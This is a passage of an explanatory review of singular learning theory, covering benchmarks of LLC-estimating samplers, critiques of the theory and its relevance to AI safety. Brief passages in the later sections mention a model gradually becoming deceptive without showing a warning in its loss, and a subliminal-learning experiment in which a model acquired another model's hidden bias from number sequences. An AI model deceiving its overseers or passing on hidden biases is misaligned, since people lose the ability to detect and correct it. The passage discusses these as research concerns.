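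The main experiments used special parameters in four classes of network, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The researchers used 100 learning problems, ran each sampler for 50,000 steps and averaged the loss over the last 5,000. They repeated this for a range of step sizes and compared the estimates with the true values.

Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range, which would make a good step size easier to find without knowing the correct value in advance. Their estimates also varied less from network to network. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. The two adaptive samplers' advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

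The researchers also checked how often the estimates put two networks in the correct order. This matters because most studies of training rely more on whether the LLC rises or falls than on its exact value. The adaptive samplers again did better across more step sizes in the larger networks. They ranked the networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When RMSPropSGLD's step size is too large, the loss spikes and the estimates become orders of magnitude larger than d/2, the theoretical maximum for a network with d parameters. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, without an obvious warning.

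They also tried SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They estimated the parameter-restricted LLC of individual heads throughout training, using four step sizes spanning a factor of 30. For the head whose results they show, RMSPropSGLD's curves agreed better across step sizes and its loss had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD stopped returning numbers, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones. There is no true value to compare against for this model, so the experiment shows that RMSPropSGLD is more consistent there but not whether it is accurate.

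### Where the recommended sampler does worse

The ranking of samplers changes on small networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic parameters directly in networks with two to five layers, widths of 5 to 50, and at most 12,500 parameters. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall. Plain SGLD did about as well at generic parameters but underestimated the LLC at special ones.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at generic parameters, and the authors have no explanation for this. The estimates varied less there than at special parameters. Each sampler ran at the step size that had given it the best average accuracy, so poor tuning is unlikely to have caused the overestimates. Researchers can't choose a step size this way when the true LLC is unknown.

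This is a more serious problem for RMSPropSGLD than its success at 10 million parameters suggests, because trained networks may resemble the generic cases. In the earlier example of the cross ab = 0, gradient flow reached the highly degenerate centre only from a balanced start. If larger networks behave similarly, the program's preferred sampler has a known bias at the kind of minimum that training tends to find. Nobody knows whether the bias persists in large networks, because the exact values at generic parameters are too hard to compute.

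Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the codimension, which in general is only an upper limit. For example, the loss L = x⁴ has one parameter and a single minimum, so half its codimension is 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4. Nonlinear networks can have minima that are flatter in this way, and the benchmark can't test how well a sampler measures them. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to consider this when applying their results to other networks.

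### Reading LLC curves over training

The benchmark gives more reason to trust the shape of an LLC curve than its height, but even the shape needs checking, because the ranking test was probably easier than comparing two moments in training. The networks in the largest class ranged from two layers of width 500 to 40 layers of width 3,000, or from half a million to 360 million parameters, so many pairs had very different LLCs. The LLCs of two checkpoints of one network might differ by only a few per cent, and the benchmark didn't test whether samplers can order such close values.

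The unexplained bias could also distort a curve of LLC estimates. If a network moves from a highly degenerate region to a less degenerate one, its true LLC rises, and an adaptive sampler may also start to overestimate it. The curve would then correctly rise, but by too much.

The LLC describes a minimum, and the benchmark starts every sampler exactly at one, but a network halfway through training usually has not reached a minimum. The sampler can then drift downhill, which lowers the average loss and therefore the estimate, and can even make the estimate negative. In that case, the LLC curve partly reflects how far the network is from a minimum.

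LLC estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that estimated the final LLC of the same trained model while changing only these settings. The estimate followed a log-linear relationship with γ. The paper concludes that exact comparisons with theory are difficult and that researchers must keep the settings constant when they compare estimates. It also notes that a sampler with too small a step size may barely move and return an LLC near zero.

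Settings cannot always be held constant. In the particle simulator, no single setting worked for every attention head throughout training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports tuning the step size to keep SGLD numerically stable, with values from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. Such tuning is reasonable within an experiment, but it makes the heights of curves from different experiments hard to compare. A plateau is more convincing if it appears at several step sizes and if independent sampler runs settle at the same loss.

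### Later use of the benchmark

Later studies have mostly used the recommended sampler rather than extending the benchmark. The sampler, RMSPropSGLD, dates from 2016, and Hitchcock and Hoogland supplied evidence for it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) used SGLD with the same kind of adaptive step size to estimate the LLC of transformers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) used it for models that learn from rewards.

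*Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites the benchmark's version of RMSPropSGLD and applies it to a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. The reward model is based on Google's Gemma 2 and has 9 billion parameters, about 90 times the nominal size of the benchmark's largest class. RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step size by the typical size of its gradient plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. The paper sets this constant to 0.1, which differs from the benchmark's setting and could matter. For parameters whose gradients are much smaller than 0.1, the constant makes up most of the divisor, so the step sizes are nearly equal and the sampler behaves much like plain SGLD.

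Hitchcock and colleagues also go beyond the tested conditions in their 2026 paper on susceptibilities. They cite the benchmark as evidence that sampling recovers local geometry, but they set nβ to 50 for the network that generates grids and 1,385 for the particle simulator, far below the benchmark's 72,400. A lower nβ lets the sampler accept larger increases in loss and explore a wider region. A susceptibility is a different quantity from the LLC and doesn't require the same temperature, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the sampler works at these values.

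The researchers chose the settings by inspecting plots of the loss during sampling. They rejected any setting that produced large spikes, failed to level off or led independent runs to different values. These checks don't depend on the result they hoped to find, which guards against choosing settings because they produce an attractive curve. However, they did not systematically study how much their results depend on the settings, and they name this as a priority for future work.

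They argue that successful predictions also support their measurements, as when the susceptibility correctly indicated which grids would speed up learning. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence from language. They used RMSPropSGLD to estimate how strongly training on one piece of text affects a model's loss on another, and thanked Hitchcock for help with the sampler's settings. In a small language model, the influence of repeated patterns rose sharply as the induction circuit formed. Giving such patterns extra weight during training sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when the researchers did it as the circuit began to form than when they did it earlier. A sampler could pass such a test and still estimate the LLC incorrectly, but its output must contain some information about how the network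 learns.

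## Criticism of the program's relevance to AI safety

Even perfect LLC estimates would help with AI safety only if they showed something important about real networks, and in time for developers to use it. Several researchers have questioned whether they can do this. They criticise SLT or the 2023 agenda, not Hitchcock, and most wrote before Hitchcock's first paper appeared, but some of their arguments also apply to the two papers.

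### Low LLC and simple functions

Joar Skalse (2023), in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, argued that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. A large network could fit its training data with many functions, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. A Bayesian learner's preference for regions with a low LLC could explain this if those regions contained simple functions, but Skalse argues that SLT doesn't show that they do. Which functions have a low LLC depends on how the parameters combine to produce them, and SLT assumes almost nothing about that.

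Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. Skalse says that x⁴ has a lower LLC than the simpler function 1, but both have an LLC of 5/2 when each is taken as the true function. Only the multiplicity, which has a much weaker effect, favours x⁴. The model f(x) = a³ + bx⁴ does give x⁴ the lower LLC, as Skalse wanted. If the true function is x⁴, a must be near zero, where the loss rises only as a⁶, and the LLC is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. If the true function is 1, the loss rises quadratically in both parameters and the LLC is 1.

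Murfet accepted most of the argument. Murfet replied that the LLC measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, and was never a model-free measure of simplicity. Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks generalise on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Both expected SLT to be more useful for understanding phase transitions.

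Skalse's other main complaint was that SLT's theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. Murfet answered that only experiments can show whether the limit is a good guide, and that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well in toy models with little data. Skalse did not share the common objection that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, because the two seem to give similar results in practice. Murfet thought the difference was more serious than Skalse did.

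Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Hitchcock's papers, because they don't use the LLC to explain generalisation. The criticism does limit what can be inferred from a rising LLC. When a collision detection head's LLC goes up, its parameters have to be set more precisely, but the head isn't necessarily computing a more complicated function.

### Networks that are only nearly degenerate

A more awkward problem, raised by Dmitry Vaintrob in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that a tiny change to the loss can destroy exact degeneracy. For example, L = x⁴ + 0.000001x² has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, where the loss is below about 10⁻¹². With far fewer than a trillion data points, a Bayesian learner would behave as if the loss were x⁴, and an estimate of the LLC would be near 1/4. That estimate correctly describes how flat the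 loss is at the relevant scale, but it isn't the number in Watanabe's theorem.

Vaintrob argues that such near-degeneracy is typical of real networks, and that with so many parameters, the amount of data needed before the theorem applies could be exponentially large. In one example, a two-layer linear network has to reproduce a weight matrix from a trained model. SLT's approximation works if some of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. But in trained networks, most singular values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The thousandth would still be 3% to 13% of the first, with no gap between the large values and the negligible ones. Vaintrob finds that SLT's approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong in this case.

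This objection applies to the benchmark. Hitchcock and Hoogland used linear networks whose matrices have exact zeros, the case where the theorem holds. Their results show that a sampler can recover the LLC there, but not that an estimate for a real transformer is its LLC rather than its flatness at one particular scale.

This criticism applies less to the power laws in the simulator. In the valley above, gradient flow follows a power law until x falls to about 0.001, then becomes exponential. Over the short stretches of training that Hitchcock and colleagues fitted, a nearly degenerate valley would explain the power laws as well as an exactly degenerate one.

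Vaintrob also admires much of the empirical work from Timaeus, and argues that it relies only on general links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning and that none of it requires a network to be near an exact singularity. On this view, researchers should keep the measurements and describe them in terms of physics, without claiming that singularities explain them.

### Independent tests

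Anish Lakkapragada, a statistician at Yale, tested SLT on small models in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, with mixed results. One set of experiments concerned grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later. Lakkapragada borrowed a hypothesis from chemistry, that this delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their delays followed the expected trend only loosely. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so that test was inconclusive.

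These results are weak evidence about SLT, because the theory doesn't predict waiting times. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured only the difference between the states. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barriers as a next step.

The tests of the LLC itself are more informative. For a two-layer linear network of width 100 and rank r, the theory predicts an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed a curve of the right shape, with the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², but its coefficients were 13% to 14% too small. For ordinary polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of half the degree.

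Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials identical. They can only be nearly identical, since two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ never exceeds 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. The models also had only 500 data points, too few to determine a thousand coefficients. Both explanations support Vaintrob's view that the estimate reflects how many parameters matter at the scale of the measurement.

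SLT also has competitors. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey several attempts at a fundamental theory of how networks learn. They see developmental interpretability as pursuing the same goal as their own approach with different tools, and they expect both to benefit from sharing them. They judge success by quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, a harder test than finding that an LLC curve bends when a known structure forms.

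### Danger without a sudden change

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), the program's founders, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, warned that their emphasis on transitions could cause problems. Too few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might be so frequent that researchers could not tell which ones were important. A single transition might also involve most of the network, so that identifying it would not make the network easier to understand. Even if researchers understood each structure, they might not be able to combine their findings into an account of the whole model.

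The argument that extrapolation fails when a change is sudden comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who commented that the agenda understated its case. The argument is a good reason to watch for transitions, but it assumes that observers already track the right quantity. If a model slowly became more deceptive, people who measured only its loss would get no warning.

How sharp a transition looks also depends on what one measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sudden change in behaviour. Conversely, many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear whether phase transitions mattered in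 very large models. At the time, the program's best evidence came from transformers with about three million parameters.

A warning also has to come early enough. Mikhail Samin, another commenter on the agenda, asked whether researchers could find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet replied that in toy models the learning coefficient had changed earlier than the network's performance, but he didn't know whether it changed early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. More than three years later, Barez and colleagues found the evidence for the LLC still largely retrospective. Researchers had matched its changes to known events after training, but no one had shown that it could predict a transition.

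Hitchcock's simulator study has the same limitation, since it identified the power laws from completed runs. It also gives some reason to look beyond transitions. Much of the development it describes is long, slow improvement after a head has started to detect collisions, and the head's eventual reliability depends on this improvement as well as on when the head first appears.

### Kosoy's missing pieces

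Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a separate mathematical agenda for alignment, reviewed the 2023 agenda and called it one of the most interesting in the field. Kosoy liked that it addressed deep learning directly, with a powerful mathematical tool and a good balance of theory and experiment, but doubted that phase transitions should be its main focus. Kosoy considers generalisation more important, because developers need to know when training that produces good behaviour in one setting will also do so in another. A sufficiently general theory might even help to infer human values from human behaviour, since people also learn.

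Kosoy identified two gaps in SLT. First, the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which requires too much computation to run, rather than the training that developers actually use. Kosoy suggested replacing the ideal learner with a practical sampling algorithm and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long the algorithm takes to settle. Second, SLT doesn't explain what makes neural networks special among all the models it covers. Skalse made a similar complaint, but would study directly how parameters map to functions and thinks SLT's machinery would then be unnecessary. Kosoy thinks SLT would become the theory of deep learning if someone filled both gaps.

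The benchmark is only slightly relevant to the first gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed how well practical samplers approximate the Bayesian average near a known minimum. They used the samplers to measure networks, not to model how training finds a minimum. But a theory of settling times like the one Kosoy proposes would help both projects, because researchers would then know how long a sampler has to run before they can trust it.

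### Whether the research could speed up dangerous AI

A better theory of learning might help companies build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. When Filan raised this concern, Murfet called it a difficult question and admitted to having no systematic way of answering it. Murfet thought the answer depended on what was limiting AI progress. If companies could reach dangerous capabilities without deep new insights, theoretical research would add little to the danger. But if progress stalled for lack of theory, SLT might help someone design a better architecture, and the program would have to reconsider its work.

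Murfet thought the evidence favoured the first case, because progress in capabilities had needed almost no theory, while alignment might not be solvable without it. Later events fit his claim about capabilities. Resolution cites rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and frontier models doing mathematical research, and neither came from SLT. His claim about alignment is harder to assess, because slow progress in alignment doesn't show that theory is what it lacks.

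The benchmark and the simulator study do little to help a company build a stronger model. The concern is more serious for the program's newer work on training data. Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to choose grids from which a network learned faster, which improved a capability, though a harmless one. The same method could in principle make any training run more efficient. Resolution's policy is to publish openly after reviewing work for possible misuse.

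### Whether it can reach frontier models in time

Resolution itself raises the problem of timing. Its founders think that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years, yet they concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how developers train frontier models. Barez and colleagues expect developmental interpretability to have an impact only in the long term. They rate its scalability as low and its robustness against deceptive models as unknown. They also note that the research needs copies of a model saved during training, which outsiders rarely get.

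Resolution's answer is to automate much of the research, with AI systems doing mathematics and running experiments while people choose the directions. The founders argue that theory makes automation safer because results must pass both mathematical and experimental checks. But they think AI systems don't yet match the best researchers' judgement in choosing good definitions and worthwhile experiments. They also say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest.

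The hardest objection for the program to answer is that its theory could be right and still arrive too late. This objection applies fully to the particle simulator, which is far from any system people fear. The benchmark could be useful sooner, since anyone who already runs these samplers on larger models can adopt its recommendations immediately.

### From detecting structure to choosing data

Since 2025, researchers in the program have put more effort into measuring how a network responds to changes in its data. Murfet gave a reason for this in the 2024 interview, drawing on an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Developers mostly align models by adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. Skills such as reasoning help explain a huge range of data, so a model may learn them more deeply than the behaviour its developers add. When circumstances change, the model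 might keep the skills but lose the good behaviour. To find out, researchers need to know which structures in the model depend on which data.

Susceptibilities, which Hitchcock and colleagues applied to the simulator, measure this kind of dependence. In the general case, a change in the data adds a small term h·ΔL to the loss. For any quantity φ that can be computed from the network's parameters, the average over nearby settings then changes at the rate

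dE[φ]/dh = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL),

evaluated at h = 0. The covariance, Cov, measures how φ and ΔL vary together across the settings that the sampler visits. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a change without retraining the network.

The grid experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues partly answers the complaint that the program's evidence is retrospective, because they predicted which grids would speed up learning before they retrained the network. But the task was artificial, and they predicted the effect of a change in data rather than the emergence of an unknown structure.

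Developers can also shape a model through its data without any of this theory. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge and resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. To be useful for shaping models, susceptibilities will have to do something that such filtering can't.

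One candidate is data whose effect isn't visible in its content. In experiments on subliminal learning, which the same survey covers, a model picked up another model's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other had produced. A content filter would miss the bias because the data contains only numbers. A susceptibility might in principle reveal the effect, if researchers knew which quantity in the network to watch.

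The founders of Resolution acknowledge a limit that follows from that condition. They write that SLT might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene to influence a model's behaviour) but "not the settings for those knobs" (what the behaviour should be). In the grid experiment the setting was obvious, because a grid either contains a path or doesn't. No comparable test exists for whether a powerful AI system is honest. Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. It expects learning theory to help scalable oversight in turn, by showing whether ordinary training can reach the safe outcomes that an oversight method should produce in theory.

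The newer work depends on accurate local sampling even more than LLC estimates do. Suppose a sampler covers only half the true width of a valley in a direction where the loss rises quadratically. That direction's contribution to the average loss, and so to the LLC estimate, falls to a quarter of its correct value. If ΔL is also quadratic in that direction, the direction's contribution to the covariance between the loss and ΔL falls to a sixteenth. Murfet told Filan that it was a mystery why SGLD worked as well as it did even on deep linear networks, and that much of the program's future work would depend on understanding such samplers. Hitchcock and Hoogland have since measured how accurately several of them estimate the average loss, but a sampler that estimates it well could still get the covariances wrong.
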